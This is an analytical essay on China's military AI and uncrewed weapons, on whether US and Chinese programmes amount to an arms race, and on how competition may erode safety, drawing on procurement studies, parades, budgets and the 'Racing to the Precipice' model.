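Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies modern tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatisation" connects them through sensors and data links, so that a missile battery can fire at a ship that only a distant aircraft can see. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to sort the data, advise commanders and control uncrewed machines. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this last stage to a PLA theory called system destruction warfare, which aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its command posts, communications and sensors. AI would help the PLA find these weak points and decide faster what to do about them. Much of intelligentised warfare therefore relies on software for headquarters and does not require many robots.

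In its 2019 white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanising and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The government aimed for the PLA to be largely mechanised by 2020, largely modern by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century.

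The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's parliament adopted in March 2026, is more specific about robots. In EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", so it wants both its own drones and ways to stop other countries' drones. Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that no earlier plan under Xi Jinping mentioned unmanned and intelligent warfare. But he finds that much of the defence chapter repeats older plans, which suggests that earlier reforms achieved less than the leadership wanted.

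Xi repeated the instruction to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on 30 July 2026. He said the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's official English account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). For "intelligent" in "intelligent military system", Xinhua's Chinese text uses *zhinenghua*, the doctrine's term for intelligentised. Neither version gives a deadline for the system, names a weapon or mentions human control over the use of force.

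The Pentagon judged in its annual report on the PLA, published in December 2025, that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for this kind of war, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

### What the PLA has shown and what it has fielded

The largest public display of Chinese uncrewed weapons was the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. Peng (2025) wrote in *Are robot weapons replacing human soldiers?*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, that the display suggested a future in which soldiers may no longer be needed on the front line. She also noted that the organisers had given almost no details of the weapons. The machines on display may have been finished weapons, prototypes or mock-ups.

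The defence publisher Janes counted seven new types of uncrewed aircraft at the parade. Several resembled "loyal wingmen", the counterparts of the American fighter drones. The Chinese aircraft with the best public record is the GJ-11, an older stealth drone first shown in a parade in 2019. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11 flying with two kinds of crewed jet. A year later, Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026) put its take-off weight at more than 10 tonnes and reported that it had hit a target in training. The newspaper also reported that the GJ-21, a naval version, had taken off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October. Because Global Times belongs to the party, its report is reasonable evidence that such a flight took place but poor evidence of how well the aircraft performed.

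One brigade in southern China has added drone wingmen to the ground simulators its fighter pilots train in, according to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to pilot training*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. A US Air Force research institute found that Chinese units had been testing tactics for mixed formations of crewed aircraft and drones since at least 2024. The simulators show that the air force expects its pilots to fly with drones, but the brigade may not have any yet.

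Two very large uncrewed submarines, the AJX002 and the HSU100, also crossed Tiananmen Square on trucks. A defence analyst in The Standard's *Show of might as China displays weapons in military parade* said the AJX002 was presumably for reconnaissance and the HSU100 was reportedly for laying mines. Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* gives the mine-laying role to the AJX002 instead. While analysts disagree about what the AJX002 is for, they can hardly judge how much it does without a human operator.

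On land, the parade included remote-controlled vehicles for clearing mines and evacuating casualties, and four-legged "robot wolves". The wolves weigh about 70 kilograms, and their maker, a state-owned arms company, intends them for assault, scouting and carrying supplies, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The PLA is now testing such robots, according to Fox News's summary of *China's War Wolves* (2026), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank. *China's War Wolves* argues that a force that loses machines instead of soldiers may keep advancing under heavy fire. FDD also wants Washington to do more to restrict Chinese robotics, so it has a reason to make the wolves sound formidable.

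Smaller robot dogs with guns have appeared in Chinese drills, including one with Cambodian troops in 2024. That November, the PLA asked companies for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters found this tender but could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it (*DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*). The PLA has also asked for hardware and software for humanoid robots. Cheung told a commission of the US Congress in *The PRC's Robotics Industry* that the high cost of lightweight materials still holds back humanoids in China.

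Drone swarms are further along. In March 2026 state television showed the Atlas system, in which one vehicle launches the drones, another commands them and a third provides support. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports a claim by a research institute of the state electronics company CETC that China is moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment". The institute added that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive but be of no use in battle. Chinese engineers have also built the Jiutian, an uncrewed jet of about 16 tonnes that is meant to carry swarms and first flew in December 2025. Its promoters say that it could release more than a hundred small drones in the air, though that would be much harder than a first flight.

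According to The Diplomat's *Machines in the Alleyways*, researchers linked to the PLA are studying swarms that would find and kill people in cities with very little human oversight, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The work is still research, but it comes closer than any other Chinese work to what critics of autonomous weapons fear.

China's clearest autonomous weapon is the Harpy, a small propeller aircraft that the PLA bought from Israel in the 1990s. It circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on their source without an operator approving the attack. China has since paraded anti-radar drones of its own. Chinese warships, like American ones, have automatic close-in guns.

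| Machine | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' close-in guns | Shooting down missiles | Fielded |
| Harpy and similar drones | Destroying radars | Fielded |
| GJ-11 | Strikes alongside crewed fighters | Flying with the air force in training |
| GJ-21 | The same, from ships | Trials at sea |
| Other wingman drones from the 2025 parade | Flying with crewed fighters | Display models |
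| AJX002 and HSU100 | Reconnaissance or laying mines | Display models |
| Robot wolves and armed robot dogs | Assault, scouting, transport | Trials and drills |
| Humanoid robots | Undisclosed | Requests to developers |
| Atlas swarm | Co-ordinated attack and scouting | Demonstration |
| Jiutian | Carrying a swarm | Prototype |

Only the weapons in the first two rows are known to attack without a person's approval. The PLA has not disclosed how the others choose their targets, and it may not have decided for most of them.

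### What the PLA asks suppliers for

The best evidence of what PLA units want is the notices they publish inviting companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected the notices from January 2023 to December 2024, and used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 related to AI. The model also translated the notices, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese. Their definition of AI includes autonomous vehicles and data labelling, but their first report covers command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most of the notices about robots for later.

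Many of the requests from PLA units were for naval software that could track ships by combining data from many sensors, identify submarines by their sound and help torpedoes home in on them. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). Others wanted programs that could spot camouflaged soldiers or help a missile tell its target from the background. Another request was for a "deepfake" system that could put new faces on people in videos and draw on material in at least ten languages. Probasco and colleagues think the requests reflect an effort to offset American strengths, above all in submarines and satellites.

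The sums were mostly small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They read this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail.

A request does not show that a company met it, that the product worked or that any soldier used it. The collection also leaves out classified work, which presumably includes the most advanced weapons. Some notices may not involve AI, since an "algorithm" for tracking satellites could be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a camera detects. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, so their report can't show whether the PLA's interest in autonomy is growing. Outsiders can't easily check their reading of the notices, which are no longer online and are not cited individually in the report.

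Contract awards are firmer evidence, since a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. In a companion study, CSET identified 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The work went to 1,560 organisations, and only 338 of them won more than one contract, which fits the idea of many small trials. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. Xi has spent years trying to bring private technology companies into military work, but they have not displaced the old suppliers.

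According to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, a CSET study of 343 AI contracts from 2020 found that about 120 were for autonomous vehicles, twice as many as for intelligence and surveillance. The researchers did not think that China was concentrating on lethal autonomous weapons. Software for command and for automatic targeting made up the smallest categories, and most of it seemed designed to help people make decisions. The evidence is six years old and covers only public contracts, but no later study has contradicted it with stronger evidence.

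### What holds the PLA back

The PLA last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and few of its officers have commanded troops in combat. Party leaders have complained for about a decade of "five incapables", commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by three CSET researchers, says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command. They think the PLA may use AI as a substitute for its weak officers, whereas American rules expect experienced people to judge what the software proposes.

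This distrust could push the PLA towards autonomous weapons or away from them. A leader who doubts his officers may prefer a machine that does what its programmers intended. But Xi also insists that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party’s command", as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* quotes him. A swarm that chooses its own targets out of radio contact is hard to control that closely. Cheung expects the PLA's centralised command to slow the move to full autonomy. That seems more likely for weapons that could start a war by mistake, such as armed drones near Taiwan. Party leaders would have less reason to hold back anti-missile guns or mines, which do nothing until an enemy approaches.

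Purges have made officers' positions less secure. The Pentagon's 2025 report described widespread removals of generals and admirals, some previously unreported (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). In February 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that the purges had hurt readiness and left serious gaps in the command structure. The purges also reached the department that buys weapons, whose former head, Li Shangfu, lost his post as defence minister in 2023 and his party membership a year later. Officers who have seen colleagues punished over procurement have good reason to choose a familiar state supplier over an unknown start-up. Tang sees a possible benefit, because officers who fear punishment may be less inclined to ignore reforms. Both effects may be real, and the second would take longer to show.

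Private companies face other obstacles. Many of the PLA's requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. The new five-year plan promises "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces faster, which Tang takes as a sign that the ordinary channels still don't work well.

Access to computer chips matters more for some of the PLA's plans than for others. Its units have asked for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained them on American hardware. Large models for headquarters need many such chips, so American export limits can slow their development, but a drone that recognises tanks can run on a small, cheap processor. Chinese robot makers also still depend on imports for the best actuators, the motors that move a robot's limbs.

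The PLA also lacks data. An algorithm that identifies warships or radars has to be trained on real images and signals, many of them secret, and a military that has not fought has collected few of them in battle. China's effort to learn from the war in Ukraine is the most systematic of any outside country, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but the newspaper adds that China can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. Some of the requests that CSET found were for software to translate Ukrainian documents. Pictures of destroyed tanks in Ukraine would be little help in recognising an American destroyer at night, though Chinese ships and satellites can photograph American destroyers in the western Pacific on most days of the year. Experience of an enemy who is jamming, hiding and shooting back is harder to get,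 because exercises can only imitate it.

### How much does China spend on military AI?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much China spends on military AI, and the government itself may not have a single figure. The official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), up 7 per cent on the previous year, according to *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026), a report by ЦАМТО, a Moscow centre that studies the arms trade. The published budget has no line for AI. Many contracts are secret, and AI is often one component of something larger, such as a radar or an aircraft. The PLA also benefits from research that civilian companies and local governments pay for, and it can download many of China's language models for free.

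Estimates have therefore varied widely. In a 2019 memo, CSET put Chinese defence spending on AI research in 2018 at between $300 million and $2.7 billion. The study of 2020 contracts estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, about 0.9 per cent of that year's official budget. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about $2.5 billion. If the share has tripled since 2020, which is conceivable after six years of official enthusiasm, the figure would be about $7.5 billion.

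These figures aren't comparable to the Pentagon's budget request for autonomy, because that request covers whole aircraft and boats, while the Chinese estimates are based on contracts that mention AI. China's total spending on uncrewed weapons must be much larger than any of the figures above.

### How China defines an autonomous weapon

Chinese diplomats use a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes nearly everything in the table above. In a paper for United Nations talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics:

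- The weapon is lethal.
- It works without any human intervention or control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Most analysts take this to mean that a weapon must have all five. The American directive uses the term in its ordinary, much broader sense.

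The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it chooses which radar to hit, but it falls outside the Chinese definition because it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight. A drone that hunted tanks by itself inside a marked area for half an hour would also fall outside the Chinese definition if its crew could call it back. Commanders are unlikely to want a weapon that met all five Chinese conditions, since it would be as dangerous to their own side as to the enemy.

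In a second paper in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into two groups. "Unacceptable" weapons have the five characteristics, and China proposed banning them. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time and their use complies with the laws of war. This position is closer to the American one than the 2018 paper was, because both governments would allow a weapon to pick its own targets within limits set by a person. China did not explain how much control is enough, or how a person would suspend a drone after an enemy had jammed its radio link.

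Some Western analysts think China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons lets it support a ban while keeping its own weapons out of it. In 2018 China wanted the ban to cover the use of such weapons but not their development. Chinese officials could answer that they have tried to outlaw the worst machines first, and the wording is consistent with either motive. Under a ban written in China's terms, the PLA could keep building the GJ-11, the Atlas swarm and its successors to the Harpy.

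## Are the two programmes a reaction to each other?

The United States and China are both building large uncrewed submarines, swarms of small drones, and uncrewed jets that fly beside crewed fighters. This resemblance alone does not prove that either country is arming because of the other. Dates are better evidence, as is what each government was responding to when it changed course.

| | If the rival drives the programme | If technology, other wars or industry drive it |
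|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes follow the rival's moves | Changes follow inventions, battles elsewhere or new contracts |
| Type of weapon | Matches or counters the rival's | Resembles what many countries are building |
| Budget | Rises when the rival's rises | Rises when money and suppliers are available |
| If the rival stopped | The programme would shrink | The programme would go on |

The last row is hard to test because rivals rarely stop, but the US Navy did stop once. In July 2013 it landed the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed tailless jet, on an aircraft carrier. A Chinese aircraft of much the same shape, which became the GJ-11, first flew that November. In 2016 the navy dropped its plan for a carrier-based attack drone and asked instead for an uncrewed tanker to refuel its crewed jets. China carried on, parading the GJ-11 in 2019 and flying a naval version from a ship by October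 2026. The navy did not restart its attack drone programme when China went ahead. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), the technology investor Charles Ferguson complains that America's first carrier-borne drones got clearance for early production only in May 2026.

### The offset strategy and China's AI plan

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a search for a new offset strategy, a plan to make up for an opponent's greater numbers with better technology. The Pentagon counted two earlier ones against the larger Soviet army, based on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on guided bombs and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Hagel said Russia and China had been buying advanced aircraft, submarines and longer-range missiles to blunt America's technological edge, and he wanted research on robotics, autonomous systems and big data in response. China therefore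 helped to cause the American turn to autonomy through its missiles rather than through robots of its own. It had built up those missiles partly because the United States sent two carrier groups to waters near Taiwan during the 1996 crisis.

In its 2017 budget, the Pentagon planned to spend only about $18 billion on the strategy over five years, roughly 0.6 per cent of its budget. The Trump administration soon dropped the name.

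Chinese military writers still paid close attention to American plans. Drawing on PLA writings, the American analyst Elsa Kania argued in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that these plans had influenced the PLA's early thinking on AI. Its strategists feared that the United States would use AI to widen its lead. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. China felt the fear of falling behind that de Garis described, though it was already behind.

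Another shock came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2017, two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. In July of that year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry, research and public services, with a short passage on military uses. The Go match and the hope of economic growth probably contributed as much to the plan as any American weapon did.

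American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic about a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 figure was still only about 0.2 per cent of its total request, which was small given the level of alarm.

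The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, did not start as a reply to China's plan. The Pentagon launched Maven, the image-sorting project behind its present targeting software, in April 2017, three months before the plan came out. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create Maven, says in *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, that he had more drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals than his analysts could go through, and that no military laboratory could help him in less than a couple of years.

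Swarm tests from the same period look more like a contest. In October 2016 three American fighters released 103 small drones over California. That November a Chinese supplier flew 67 at an air show in Zhuhai and showed an animated film of drones destroying a missile launcher. In June 2017 the state electronics company CETC flew 119, and it may well have chosen that number in response to the American one. But the first two tests were only weeks apart, and a swarm takes much longer to prepare, so engineers in both countries must already have been working on the idea.

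### Replicator and the parade of 2025

When Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, she said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. This is the plainest statement by an American official that China was the reason for buying autonomous machines. But her argument would have held even if the PLA had owned no drones, and China could have responded by building more ships, so the statement is not evidence of a race in autonomous weapons.

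The American response to China's September 2025 parade is the best example of a reaction in kind. Three American defence and intelligence officials told the newspaper that the parade had led the Pentagon to conclude the United States was behind China in uncrewed combat aircraft. Officials then pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril started making its fighter drone, Fury, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

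The parade may have brought production forward, but it did not prompt the decision to build the aircraft. The air force had picked Fury in 2024, Anduril had chosen its Ohio site in January 2025, and General Atomics' competing drone flew before the parade. Even the effect on timing is uncertain, because the officials spoke anonymously and a young company competing for large orders has commercial reasons to deliver early. It is also uncertain whether the United States was behind. The machines in Beijing may have included mock-ups, and The Indian Express reports that nobody can say exactly which country leads, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still in development. The Americans could have been overestimating their rival, as they did with the Soviet Union during the missile gap.

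The Chinese aircraft may themselves have been a reaction. An experimental American drone for the same job, the XQ-58 Valkyrie, first flew in March 2019, six years before the parade. According to the same report, agents from China, the United States and Russia watch one another's factories, military displays and arms deals. Each side therefore gets early news of the other's work, and can change a programme because of a rumour or a photograph that historians will never see. This makes dates a less reliable test than they seem, and some reactions probably remain hidden.

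### Does either side cite the overtaking?

De Garis thought that China's rise to first place would sharpen the rivalry and lead to the robots. In their public documents, both governments give more immediate reasons. In 2014, Hagel was worried about the weapons China already had. The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy made preventing a conflict over Taiwan a priority. It also predicted that the United States would remain the world's leading economy as its output grew from $30 trillion to $40 trillion in the 2030s, which suggests that the administration did not expect to lose first place.

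The Senate Appropriations Committee's account of the 2027 defence bill is similar. It names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats, then lists American weaknesses that the fighting of 2026 exposed, such as thin munitions stocks, limited factory capacity and slow purchasing. The committee mentions GDP only to compare American defence spending, 3.22 per cent of GDP, with the higher Cold War average.

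Some American officials do talk about China overtaking the United States, but they mean in technology. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, warned that China could overtake the United States in the AI race and put American military and economic superiority at risk, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May he had told senators the United States was six to twelve months ahead and had recently gained a few months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has also warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In both men's warnings the machines come first and the change in economic rank follows, which reverses de Garis's order of events.

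Chinese documents contain a similar mix. The 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and seeking absolute military superiority, and it discussed Taiwan at length. It described the PLA as behind, not as the military of a country about to become the leading power. If economic forecasts mattered much to defence ministries, some trace of them should appear in budget requests, but American defence secretaries have mostly cited Chinese ships and missiles. Secret plans on either side might give other reasons.

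### Ukraine, Iran and the supply of soldiers

The war in Ukraine explains much of the recent American interest in cheap drones. Ferguson writes that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine expects to make ten million in 2026. Ferguson also puts Chinese output at 8 to 15 million drones this year. Most Chinese drones are civilian products, though, so this figure reflects what China's factories could make in a war, not what the PLA owns.

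Iran is the other foreign example. *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), a Military Times report on a May 2026 Senate hearing, connects the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to drones in Ukraine and Iranian drone attacks on American forces in the Persian Gulf. Michael told the senators that the rules on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of what an adversary could now do and partly because of lessons from Iran. He wanted machines to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which has little to do with China, but also space-based interceptors to destroy Chinese hypersonic missiles soon after launch.

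These causes are hard to separate, because the Pentagon studies Ukraine partly to prepare for a war over Taiwan. Without China in mind, planners might have read the same reports and bought far fewer drones. But the United States would probably have wanted LUCAS, its copy of an Iranian attack drone, and small drones like Ukraine's even if China were an ally. The case that China drove the programme is much stronger for the fighter drones, which the air force needs mainly against an opponent with many modern aircraft.

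Russia has also built autonomous weapons, though it is not in a robot race with China. In 2014, the year of Hagel's speech, Russian planners set a target of making 30 per cent of their combat power autonomous by 2025. An armed vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. The United States, China and Russia had different enemies but became interested in the same technology within a few years, as one would expect if the technology itself was the main attraction.

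Recruitment shortages do not fit the timing of the two programmes well. The US Army fell about 15,000 recruits short of its goal of 60,000 in 2022 and missed its goal again in 2023, which could explain some interest in machines at the time. But it met its goals in 2024 and 2025, before the administration asked for its largest drone budget. China's shortage is still to come. Births there fell from about 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023, so the number of 18-year-olds will halve between 2034 and 2041. Even then, over four million men would turn 18 each year, and the PLA takes in roughly 400,000 recruits. It may be harder to find enough educated men who would rather serve than take a civilian job, and that could lead the PLA to buy more robots in the 2030s whatever the Americans do.

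### Companies and the story of a race

American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China, and some have profited from it. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later decided that this was a sales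 pitch.

These examples come from a Transformer article based on a paper that its author is writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, and others. The article shows that companies pushed the story and that government money followed, but not how much less the Pentagon would have spent if they had kept quiet. Hagel's speech shows that people in the department already feared China before Silicon Valley took up the theme. Other companies use the same rivalry to argue for the opposite policy. Nvidia, which wants to sell more of its AI chips abroad, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped American policy on China.

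At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that the government paid for the atomic bomb itself, whereas private companies now lead the work on drones and AI. She worried that companies might end up writing the rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of a race makes technology companies seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. A state that depends on a few suppliers may find it hard to cancel their programmes, which would be a domestic cause of the momentum de Garis predicted.

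Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). One piece of evidence is that AI+, China's main programme for AI in the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Another is that the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the related point that American companies are mostly racing one another. The American government has also allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips under certain conditions, which is odd for a rival in a race.

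All this concerns AGI and is a poor guide to weapons. On AGI, China says in its latest five-year plan only that it will explore ways to develop it, but it firmly promises to speed up work on uncrewed forces. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to build superintelligence, the two militaries could still be competing hard in drones.

A mistaken belief that there is a race can also start one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that when American officials talk and spend as if they were in a race, Chinese officials see aggressive intent and spend more, which seems to prove the Americans right. Arbel and Tokson give no example of a Chinese programme that began this way. The 2025 parade is a partial example from the American side, because officials there acted on an impression of Chinese strength that they could not fully check.

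Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge leaks through publications, copying and theft, so a leader who speeds up also helps the follower. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that works through problems step by step four months after OpenAI released o1, its first model of that kind. If the PLA builds its software on such models, Chinese and American systems will look alike even where neither side fears the other's version. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft, where the advantage lies in manufacturing. A lead in uncrewed jets like Fury would probably last longer than one in AI models but not as long as one in stealth aircraft.

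### Is "arms race" the right term?

People who oppose autonomous weapons talk of an arms race as readily as people who sell them. In 2015 prominent AI researchers wrote in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons, thinks the label is wrong. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he applies Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending and rivals of roughly comparable strength. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25.

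Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet the other conditions for an arms race, but he considered the spending far too low. Bloomberg Government had estimated that AI research made up about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion for 2020. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at about 1 per cent and said AI was "not even a priority" for the Defense Department, whose purchases showed that it cared most about the F-35 fighter. American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is five to ten years behind the laboratories. He therefore sees the contest as one of adoption, in which the side that learns to use ordinary AI well gains more than the side with the newest model. Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, compares AI to electricity,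 which he notes nobody describes as the subject of an arms race.

A small share of the budget is weaker evidence than Scharre suggests. The Manhattan Project also took only about 0.7 per cent of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War, though it was a high priority. The analogy with electricity is limited too, since it fits AI in general better than it fits an armed drone, which a rival can count and copy.

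The budget has also changed since Scharre wrote. The administration's request for autonomous and other uncrewed systems rose about fourfold between 2026 and 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the 2027 request totals $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before, and includes $75 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons. A 42 per cent rise would easily pass Wallace's threshold, but this is only a request, and $350 billion of it was in the package that will probably not pass. Without that money the total would be about $1.15 trillion, a rise of roughly 9 per cent before inflation. If Congress added the $92 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee wants, the rise would be nearly 18 per cent.

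Losing the package might not hurt autonomy much. Michael has said the department may have to make trade-offs and could favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. If it did, spending on autonomous weapons would grow quickly within an ordinary budget, and Wallace's measure would miss it.

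Wallace's definition also requires both sides to speed up. China's official defence budget grew by 7 per cent in 2026, which is between his normal and racing rates, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of that went on uncrewed weapons. Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, which does not require abnormal growth in spending. He does allow one looser use of "race", borrowed from biologists, for a contest in which each side automates more decisions to react faster than the other.

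## Does competition lower standards of safety and human control?

Scharre allows for a race to automate decisions, which could be dangerous even if neither military budget grows unusually fast. A government in a hurry may field weapons before testing them properly, or stop requiring people to approve what the weapons do. Either can happen without the other, since a thoroughly tested drone may attack without anyone's approval and a remotely controlled one may be badly made.

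### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could erode safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

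A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and its expected payoff is s × e higher if it wins than if a rival does. But its AI is also more likely to fail in cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

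The table applies the model's formulas to four cases and to three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

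Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely. Having more teams usually makes one more likely, because a team with little chance of winning loses little by being reckless. The risk also rises when skill matters less, as in the last row, because a team can then gain more by dropping precautions.

Information about a rival's progress can calm a race or make it more dangerous. Satellite photographs calmed fears of a missile gap because they showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. But in this model, a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. News that a rival is nearly level therefore makes a disaster more likely.

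Later work qualifies these results. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy does well. If someone can win quickly, those who ignore safety come out ahead, which harms society. If the race is long, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that players who are behind are the ones who cut corners. The most explicit official case for haste comes from the United States, which believes it is ahead, although the experiment might lead one to expect it from China, which described itself as the laggard in 2019.

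### Speed and testing in the Pentagon

In the January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His reason was that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future". Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend, but Hegseth did not define it or say how much misalignment would be too much. The unclassified text refers to "adversaries" but never mentions China.

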